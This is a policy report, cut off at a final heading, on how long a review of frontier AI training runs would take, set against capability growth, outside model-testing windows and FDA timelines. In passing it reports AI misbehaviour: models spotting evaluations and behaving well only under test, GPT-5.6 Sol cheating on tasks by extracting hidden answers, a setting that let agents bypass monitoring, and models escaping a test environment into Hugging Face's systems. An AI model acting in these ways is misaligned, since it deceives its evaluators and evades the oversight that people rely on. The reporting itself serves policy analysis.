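# How long should review of a frontier AI training run take, and what does delay cost?

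## What would a training licence review, and how fast do frontier models change?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), five to ten firms in the United States build these models, each of which costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A developer makes such a model in a training run, which is a long computation on thousands of specialised chips. The computation adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model can do useful work such as writing software.

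Some legislators and researchers want to require a training licence, which is a public body's permission to start a training run above a set size or capability threshold. A release review comes later, when a government or outside body examines a finished model before the developer offers it to users. Almost every time limit that legislators have so far proposed for AI concerns release, and a sensible limit for testing a finished model may not suit the review of a plan to build one.

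### The stages of a run

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of a frontier model into three stages: assembling or renting the hardware, training the model, and deploying it. Training has two main parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a collection that covers nearly the whole internet. In post-training, the developer refines the model, partly with worked examples and partly with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts at a task and strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Post-training used to take roughly 1% of the computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put the share at 10 to 20%, and that many expected it to rise. After training, the developer tests the model and releases it, perhaps following a period of internal use.

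A government could require permission at any of these points. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer that model to customers. He also describes a single licence that the developer gets before work begins and keeps by meeting conditions throughout, and a deployment licence with conditions that apply retroactively to the training. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, discusses a further checkpoint, between training and release, at which a developer would have to evaluate an internal model before using it to build the next one.

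When a developer applies for a training licence, there is no model to test because the weights are still random numbers. A reviewer would have to rely on the developer's plans and record: the size of the run, the security of the data centre, test results from the previous model, the schedule of tests during training, and the findings that would make the developer stop. Most of Smith's proposed licence conditions are of this sort, including secure facilities, controls on who can access the weights, insider-threat programmes, and regular evaluations during the run.

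The case for requiring a licence so early is that some harms can occur before a model is released. Smith points out that a rival state could steal a model trained in a poorly secured data centre, and a review at release would come too late to prevent the theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training. They add that a model's capabilities and tendencies are also hardest to establish during training, which is a problem for any licensing body.

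### Who wants a training licence, and what would count as a run

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework in 2023 that included licences for advanced models. A more drastic proposal came in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has rules and model review processes in place. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reads the bill as in effect a permit system, under which a Department of Artificial Intelligence would authorise laboratories to work on "advanced" AI and could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology changed. On that reading, the permit goes to the laboratory, and timing depends heavily on whether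 a developer waits once or before every run.

Other bills would restrict deployment but not training. S.2938, a 2025 Senate bill whose text is on congress.wiki, would bar a developer from deploying an advanced system unless it complied with a federal evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day.

Lorica, who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, would rather apply existing law sector by sector, and doubts that anyone can write an enforceable definition of the self-improving AI that some people propose pausing. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that frontier developers may need regulation, even stringent regulation, but think it should apply to large companies (identified, say, by annual research spending) rather than to models that cross a technical threshold.

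Their main example is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which owed its gains to reinforcement learning and longer computation when answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly used fewer operations than the bill's threshold.

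A training licence would have this problem too, along with several others that Ball and Ramakrishnan list. Runs routinely fail partway and restart from a saved checkpoint. Developers use computation to generate artificial training data. Future models may keep learning after release. A licensing statute would have to specify which of these activities belong to the licensed run. If a restart or a new round of reinforcement learning needed fresh permission, a developer could face several reviews for one model.

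### Run lengths and release cycles

Large training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, examined 38 language models published since 2020, each among the five largest by computation at the time. It found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It expects this growth to end because runs longer than about nine months waste money.

In a simplified version of the argument, a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier allows a longer run, of L years, but commits the developer to older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the result is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms improve by a factor of about 3 and the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.35. The combined factor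 is about 4.05 a year, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4. The best length is therefore about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate (its range is 6.1 to 14.2 months).

Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this limit around May 2027, though the trend is uncertain enough that the date could fall anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. On the same trend line, a large run would take about four months in early 2025 and seven to eight months at the end of 2026. These durations are estimates from the fitted line, not reported figures for particular models.

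New models appear much more often than that. The release cycle is the time between a developer's release of one frontier model and its release of the next. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The evaluation non-profit METR keeps a longer record on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which lists the date METR added each model it had measured.

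| Developer | Models and dates of entry in METR's log | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 (16 April 2025), GPT-5 (6 August), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November), GPT-5.2 (4 February 2026), GPT-5.3-Codex (20 February), GPT-5.4 (10 April) | 2.4 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (4 April 2025), Opus 4.1 (6 August), Sonnet 4.5 (30 September), Opus 4.5 (19 December), Opus 4.6 (20 February 2026), Mythos Preview (8 May) | 2.6 months |
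| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (3 February 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro (15 April) | 2.3 months |

Entry dates only approximate release dates. METR can take weeks to measure a model and skips some (GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were missing in spring 2026), so the true cycles are probably somewhat shorter. The pace continued after the log's last entry. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and by November Anthropic's Opus line had reached version 5.5.

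A developer can release a model every ten weeks even if each training run takes seven months, because it can overlap runs and repeat the post-training on one pretrained base to produce several models. The scope of a training licence therefore matters as much as its duration. If only new pretraining runs needed a licence, many releases would not require a review, but if post-training needed one too, nearly every model could require a review.

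### How much capability changes during a review

Counting releases doesn't show how much better each model is. The most widely used measure of improvement is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

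Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, according to METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. In January, METR (2026) estimated slower growth, with a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole record and 131 days for models since 2023.

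If a trend holds, the quantity it tracks grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over a review of t months, where d is the doubling time in months. The table applies this to reviews of various lengths. Its last column assumes a release cycle of two and a half months.

| Elapsed time | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 131 days | Growth, doubling every 196 days | Release cycles that pass |
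|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.1× | 0.4 |
| 3 months | 1.8× | 1.6× | 1.4× | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 3.2× | 2.6× | 1.9× | 2.4 |
| 10 months | 6.9× | 5.0× | 2.9× | 4.0 |
| 12 months | 10× | 6.9× | 3.6× | 4.8 |
| 18 months | 32× | 18× | 6.9× | 7.2 |

The choice of trend makes little difference for a review of three months or less, but over eighteen months the frontier moves by a factor of 7 or 32, depending on the trend used.

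The ratios are more certain than the horizons themselves. Cotra gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Because growth compounds, a doubling time 10% longer or shorter would still change the 32 in the last row to 23 or 47.

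The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for an AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Current models' horizons are well above 30 minutes, so the finding casts more doubt on the historical trend than on comparisons between those models.

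A larger doubt is whether any of this carries over from tidy software tasks to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of METR's November tests called for judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations models designed for them useful. Using figures from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real research work, at 80% reliability, are 33 to 41 times shorter than METR-style estimates for the same models. He also argues that OpenAI's horizons grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend implies. Four months is a short record, and his METR-style figures are conversions from a different capability index. But if he is right about the growth rate, the 3.6-month column overstates what a review would miss.

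But every figure in the table would be too low if the trend steepened during a long review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises another METR report, on Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research.

A training application relies heavily on tests of earlier models, so the growth factors are a better guide to how outdated a reviewer's evidence becomes than to what a developer loses by waiting. None of these figures measures that loss, because the developer's staff can still improve algorithms, run smaller experiments and refine existing models during the wait. If every developer had to wait, the frontier would also presumably advance more slowly than the table assumes.

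### The parts of elapsed review time

All of this depends on elapsed time, from the day a developer applies to the day it gets an answer, and regulators often report something shorter. An application may first sit in a queue until staff are free. The regulator then makes a completeness check, a first look that decides whether the review clock starts. The review clock is the period the regulator has to decide, counted from a defined starting event, such as acceptance of the file as complete. Active review time is the time the regulator spends working on the application. If staff need answers from the applicant, they may call a clock stop, a pause that lasts until the answers arrive. For an application that goes through these steps one after another:

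elapsed time = queue + completeness check + active review time + clock stops

Scrutiny happens only during active review. More staff would shorten the queue, and clearer instructions to applicants would shorten the completeness check and the clock stops. Neither change would make the review less rigorous.

Suppose an application for a training licence waits 21 days in a queue, spends 14 days in a completeness check, receives 60 days of active review and loses 45 days to clock stops. The regulator can truthfully report a 60-day review, even though the developer has waited 140 days. At METR's current doubling time, the time horizons of frontier models would grow about 1.5 times in 60 days and 2.4 times in 140.

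## How long do outside tests of frontier models take now?

Testing by outsiders, usually in the last weeks before release, is the closest thing frontier models now have to a licensing review. The developer gives an evaluator access to a checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and the evaluator tests it for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour. The developer then reports the findings in a system card, a document on the model's capabilities and risks. METR does much of this work, as do two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

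These tests happen after training, and most require the developer's consent. Their records are still the best available evidence of how much skilled people can learn about an AI system in a given number of days.

### Access windows since 2024

The table below draws on *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, in which the blogger miclchen collected the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Miclchen used an AI model for the search and spot-checked the results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 confirms the shortest period listed.

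| Model and release date | Evaluator | Disclosed period |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | about 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or 3 weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days at most |
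| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

Most of these periods are between one and three weeks. Many developers never publish a duration, so the list can't establish an industry average, but nothing in it suggests that testing periods have lengthened as models have improved. Some early periods were longer. Outside testers worked with successive versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024.

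There is less public information about tests from later in 2026. In June, METR (2026) published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that lists the versions and documents METR received but gives no dates. In September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give the UK institute access to its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

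### Access time and testing time

Evaluators actively work for only part of an access window. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the model's release on 7 August, and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, after about three weeks of testing. CAISI's one-week window for Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

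Evaluators spend part of the testing window setting up their tools and writing up results, and they may lose more of it if the developer changes the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. When a second version arrives, an evaluator has to decide whether the earlier results still hold or the tests need repeating.

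The length of a test in days also doesn't account for how many evaluators worked on it or how much access they had. Evaluators who can only send queries must estimate how often a model does something by asking it many times. If the developer also shows them the probability the model assigns to each possible next fragment of text, they can estimate some of those rates directly. A regulator with better access could therefore learn more in the same week, but the developer would run a greater risk of leaking trade secrets.

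### What evaluators could not do in the time

To test a model for a dangerous ability, evaluators design tasks that require it, connect the model to suitable tools and run the tasks. They then read the transcripts to find out whether a failure reflects a real limit, a software bug or a refusal. Often they have to fix something and start again. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) concludes that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing benchmarks and find obvious vulnerabilities, but usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build tools for the particular model or repeat failed tests.

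A rushed test can overstate a danger or miss one. Missing a danger is worse if the developer or a government takes the result as a reason to go ahead.

Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it judged its time with the model too short to support any conclusion. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often said that it seemed to be under evaluation, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Apollo judged that it would learn little about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. In their joint summary, Apollo and Anthropic warn readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended.

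After its three working days, the UK institute reported that it had found no instance of Opus 4.6 sabotaging AI safety research in tests of how the model would behave when used inside an AI company. But its evaluators tried a limited number of scenarios and looked at no other route to harm. They also warned that a model might sabotage research very rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

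Test recognition was a problem here too. Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation in only 2.3% of the institute's interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Yet when asked which of two conversations was the test, it identified the right one 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. More days would have let the institute try more scenarios, but time alone would not have solved the recognition problem, which needs better methods.

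METR ran into a different obstacle with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's time horizon then depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
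| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It added that a traditional test before release can't show whether training has taught a model to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

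The terms of METR's evaluation gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reports no improper changes, but asks readers not to mistake the evaluation for robust formal oversight. A public regulator would need different terms, regardless of its deadline.

### The 20-business-day standard

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act, calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. That period covers designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

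Of the tests in the table, only METR's test of GPT-5 came close to the standard period of 20 business days, or four weeks. METR had 17 business days between its first checkpoint and its preliminary results, or 20 if its access lasted until the day before release. The UK institute's test of Opus 4.6 took 15% of the standard period.

Neither document sets a time limit for review. The Code gives its figure as an example of adequate time, and both figures cover only evaluators' work on a model that already exists. A licensing body would need additional time to weigh the findings and decide.

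Charnock and colleagues see drawbacks to a longer window. The developer has to assign staff to oversee the evaluators, it may have to postpone the release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer describe the version the developer sells. Developers can partly manage the last problem. The UK institute, for example, tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later found that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

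A four-week test would fill more than a third of the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But much of it could overlap with the developer's own final tests and preparations, as METR's work on GPT-5 did. Frontier time horizons grow about 1.2-fold in four weeks, which is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The GPT-5.6 hold

In the summer of 2026, the US government delayed the general release of a finished model while it ran more tests. Estimates of the delay range from two weeks to a month, depending on the start date used.

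OpenAI was discussing the release of GPT-5.6 with the administration before Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the export controls that led to the withdrawal date from early June. Officials therefore knew about GPT-5.6 weeks before the public did, and had a preview of its abilities.

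On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would first offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported. He discussed it with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the same day. A source cited by Quartz (2026) said Lutnick wanted to verify that agencies across the government had examined the model and signed off. The source said the government had stepped in because the model had capabilities similar to those of Mythos 5. In a memo to employees, Altman wrote that he hoped for a public release a "couple of weeks later".

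The limited preview began on Friday 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies, all approved by the government, were taking part, and mentioned an additional testing period. OpenAI confirmed that it had limited the launch at the government's request.

CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. The Commerce Department had cleared a general release by the morning of 8 July, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026). A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026) and pointing to an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory licensing of model releases.

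The hold therefore lasted 12 days from the limited launch to the clearance, or 14 counting from the conversation between Altman and Lutnick. OpenAI's first contacts with officials about the release came a month or more before the clearance, but OpenAI was not ready to launch for most of that time. Twelve days is the best measure of how long the government's extra scrutiny delayed OpenAI, and the clearance came at about the time Altman had hoped for.

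Those 12 days contained only six full federal working days, because the Independence Day holiday fell in the middle. CAISI may have worked through the holiday, and it may have done much of its testing before the launch. Nobody has published CAISI's start date, its questions or the findings that would have led it to object. The 12 days also included a question-and-answer exchange with OpenAI, which a formal regime might not have counted as review time.

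A developer planning its next launch can't tell how typical this was. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and lists basic points that remained unclear in October, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

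### Review before there is a model

A regulator deciding on a training licence has no model to test yet, so it can't simply adopt the 20 business days or the 12 days of the GPT-5.6 hold. But it could use three kinds of evidence that evaluators have started to gather: forecasts from earlier models, inspections of the developer, and tests during the run.

METR has already tried forecasting. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated capability trends to put an upper limit on the risks from further development, partly because some of those risks can arise before a release. In its earlier assessment of GPT-5, METR thought incremental development was very unlikely to produce models that could automate AI research, or copy themselves and operate outside human control, unless there was a dramatic break in the trend or a major change in how developers build or equip models.

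That exception limits the method's value for licensing, because a developer that applies to start an unusually large run, or one using a new technique, may be planning a change that would break the trend. The forecast also needs a reliable measurement of the previous model. If that model's time horizon could be either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, a reviewer can say little about its successor's. A regulator that never got access to the previous model would have to rely on the developer's own figures.

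Inspecting the developer doesn't require a new model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials in which outsiders worked inside a company with access to its staff and systems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed monitoring entirely. A reviewer could look for such flaws before a run starts, and Anthropic could fix them while it waited.

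The second trial followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, planned two days at OpenAI and needed six. Even then they couldn't query the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

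Both trials were narrow. Three weeks of one person's time covered part of one company's monitoring. Review of a training application would also have to cover the security of the model's weights, the training plan and the developer's rules for stopping. More staff could examine these in parallel, so the review need not take several times three weeks. But the OpenAI trial shows that even experienced evaluators can badly misjudge how long an inspection will take when they don't yet know the systems.

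Reviewers could also ask whether the developer's methods for keeping models aligned will still work on a more capable model. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest testing those methods independently and asking technical staff whether they expect the methods to remain reliable in three, six and twelve months. For a training licence, the twelve-month answer matters most, because a run of seven or eight months may produce its final model nearly a year after the application. This part of the review is also the hardest to staff, because it requires people with the expertise of senior alignment researchers, and it takes substantial computing resources.

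Other evidence appears only during the run. When OpenAI trained its o3 model with reinforcement learning, the share of cases in which its output mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. A model can also show signs of scheming partway through training and later stop, because it has learned to reason without stating its aims. An evaluator who sees only the final version would miss these changes. Outsiders can test checkpoints while training continues, so these tests don't have to delay the start of the run or the model's release. A regulator could leave them out of the initial review, as long as it kept the power to halt the run.

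## How long do drug regulators take, and which of their permissions resembles a training licence?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may start testing a new drug on people and, usually years later, whether it may sell the drug. Decades of records show how long each decision takes. Advocates of AI licensing often cite the agency as a model. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asked Congress in 2023 for an "FDA-like regulatory regime". Marcus was talking about large-scale deployment, so his proposal would be a release review. For a training licence, the FDA's earlier permission, to start testing, may be the better guide.

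### Permission to test and permission to sell

A company that wants to try a new drug on people first files an investigational new drug application, which sets out the results of animal tests, how the company makes the drug, and the plan for the trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, and the trial can then begin even if the agency hasn't replied. The FDA can also clear the trial sooner or block it by ordering a clinical hold.

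A clinical hold can delay a proposed trial or suspend one already running, according to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*. The FDA aims to respond within 30 days of the company's reply to its objections, so the trial waits for the company to prepare that reply and then for up to another month.

Thirty days is a short time to review even a drug trial. In *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations*, the FDA says its own process "gives reviewers little time to decide". It adds that a company can significantly change a study's direction or scope once the study is under way, so the power to stop a running trial matters as much as the initial review.

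The 30 days also don't include all the scrutiny a trial receives. The same regulation requires the company to follow separate rules on informed consent and on institutional review boards, the ethics committees that must approve a trial before it enrols anyone. Many companies meet the FDA before they apply. The agency aims to schedule such a meeting within 60 days of the request, so a careful applicant may spend longer consulting the FDA than waiting for its decision.

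The second permission comes after the trials. The company submits a marketing application, a huge file of trial results and manufacturing data, and the FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the file is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the review period starts only after those 60 days, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. The agency then aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. Priority status mostly goes to drugs that promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, although some companies get it with a voucher.

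A "ten-month" review therefore takes twelve months from the day the company applies, and a "six-month" review takes eight. Reviewers start reading when the file arrives, so they are already at work during the first two months. The table compares these periods with the growth in frontier models' time horizons at METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, and with a release cycle of two and a half months.

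| Permission | Time from application to target date | Growth in time horizons | Release cycles that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| To begin human trials | 30 days | 1.2× | 0.4 |
| To sell a new drug, priority review | 8 months | 4.7× | 3.2 |
| To sell a new drug, standard review | 12 months | 10× | 4.8 |

These targets are for a decision, which may not be an approval. If the FDA finds problems, it ends the review cycle by sending the company a letter listing them. The targets don't count the time the company takes to respond. When the company resubmits, the FDA gives itself another two or six months, depending on how much there is to review. Suppose a standard application takes twelve months to reach such a letter, the company needs six months to fix the problems, and the second review takes six. The FDA has met all its targets, but the drug reaches the market after two years.

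Most applications now avoid this. Of those filed in fiscal 2024, 76% of priority and 68% of standard applications were approved in the first cycle, though the standard figure could still change. Even a first cycle can take longer than usual, because submitting major new material partway through extends the target date by three months.

### Which is the closer match?

An investigational application comes at the same stage of a drug's development as a training application would in a model's. In both cases the regulator has to decide before the main evidence exists. It relies on the applicant's plan, the safeguards, the findings that would make the applicant stop, and earlier results from animals or, for a training run, from the developer's previous model. It can also intervene later if the experiment goes wrong. A marketing application looks much more like a release review, because the product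 is finished and its test results are available.

Regulators can approve a drug trial in about 30 days partly because it exposes so few people, which weakens the case for reviewing a training licence in the same time. A first trial typically gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers who have heard the risks and agreed to take them, and doctors watch them closely. If the drug turns out to be poisonous, some of them may suffer terribly, but it can't spread to people who never enrolled.

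A training run has no such boundary. Carpenter and Ezell point out that there is little risk of anyone seizing a failed drug from the shelf and using it, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights. A model can also do damage from inside the developer's own systems, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. The people harmed in either case would not have consented, and a regulator's order to stop the run would not recover stolen weights.

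Starting a large training run is more like putting a drug on sale than starting a drug trial in terms of who could be hurt. But a run's harms, unlike a drug's toxicity, depend heavily on how well the developer secures its data centre, limits access to the weights and contains the model during tests. These precautions limit harm in the way that limited enrolment does in a drug trial, and limited enrolment is one of the main reasons the FDA can review a proposed trial in 30 days. A regulator that had already inspected a developer's precautions could reasonably decide on a particular training plan in about the same time, but without that inspection it would lack this reason for deciding so quickly.

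Smith's proposal for a separate data-centre licence would fit this arrangement. The regulator would check security, the slow part, once per site and only update that check afterwards, while the review of each run could be short.

The FDA can also move quickly because toxicologists know a good deal about how drugs hurt people. They know to check the liver, for example, and what a worrying result looks like. Animal tests often mislead, but reviewers agree on what to look for. The trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon showed that evaluators can't yet assess an existing model as reliably as toxicologists can assess a drug, let alone predict what its successor will be like.

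Drug trials also start small. Companies first test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and then move to larger trials in patients. A training licence could likewise let a run begin after a short review and require tests at set points before it continued. A training run is technically easier to pause than a drug trial because the developer can save its progress and resume later, although leaving thousands of chips idle is expensive. The approach would work only if the tests revealed danger before it caused harm, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test might pass every one.

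The investigational application is still the better match for a training licence in its timing and the evidence available. A regulator can decide on a trial plan within a month when exposure is limited, the hazards are familiar and it has the power to stop the trial. For AI, a developer could limit exposure with good security and a statute could grant the power to stop a run, but becoming familiar with the hazards will take longer.

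### How approval times fell after 1992

The FDA used to take much longer to decide whether companies could sell their drugs. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) covers all 1,355 new drugs that the agency approved from 1980 to 2022. The median review took 26.6 months before Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in October 1992, and 9.9 months after a further reform in 2012.

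In the years before 1992, critics of the FDA complained mainly about delay, which can lead to patients' deaths, and less about the drugs it turned down. Under the 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the cost of review, and in exchange the FDA commits to deciding most applications within set periods. No statute punishes the agency for missing these targets, but the law runs for only five years at a time, and KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that Congress has linked renewal of the fees to the agency's performance. That gives the FDA a strong reason to meet its targets.

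In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004) give the most careful estimate of the law's effect on speed, using data on 662 approvals from 1979 onwards. They were wary of a simple before-and-after comparison because approval times were already falling by about 1.7% a year before the law and the mix of drugs was changing (applications for AIDS drugs, for instance, often got priority). So they estimated what would have happened without the law, using a regression that allowed for the existing trend, the type of drug and its priority status.

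By their estimate, approval times would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002 even without the law. They actually fell to 14.2, so the law accounts for 6.2 of the 10 months saved, or a little under two-thirds. This assumes that the old trend would have continued, which nobody can check.

| Period or year of approval | Median time to approval | Figures from |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–86 | 27.1 months | Berndt and colleagues |
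| 1987–92 | 23.8 months | Berndt and colleagues |
| 1992–97 | 15.2 months | Berndt and colleagues |
| 1997–2002 | 12.3 months | Berndt and colleagues |
| 2012–22 | 9.9 months | Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues |
| Fiscal 2025, priority | 8.0 months | FDA |
| Fiscal 2025, standard | 12.0 months | FDA |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because part of the later improvement comes from a change in which drugs get special treatment. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues found that 49% of new drugs went through at least one special designation or expedited route before the 1992 law, and 74% did after 2012. The median for all drugs can fall because more of them qualify for the shorter review period, even if neither the short nor the standard period changes.

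The targets are also a limited guide to how long companies wait. In the law's first five years, the FDA was supposed to review 90% of standard applications within twelve months, and it generally met its targets. Yet Berndt and colleagues found that only 14% of the standard drugs it eventually approved were approved within twelve months. The slowest tenth took at least 42 months. Most of the drugs that took more than twelve months had gone through the cycle of letters and resubmissions that the clock doesn't count.

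GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), an audit by Congress's investigative arm, found a similar problem with standard drugs whose active ingredient had never been sold in the United States. Their median time rose from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 in 2001, although the median for all standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. A regulator can speed up on average while slowing down on its least familiar applications, and nearly all applications to train frontier models would be unfamiliar.

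### Staff and deadlines

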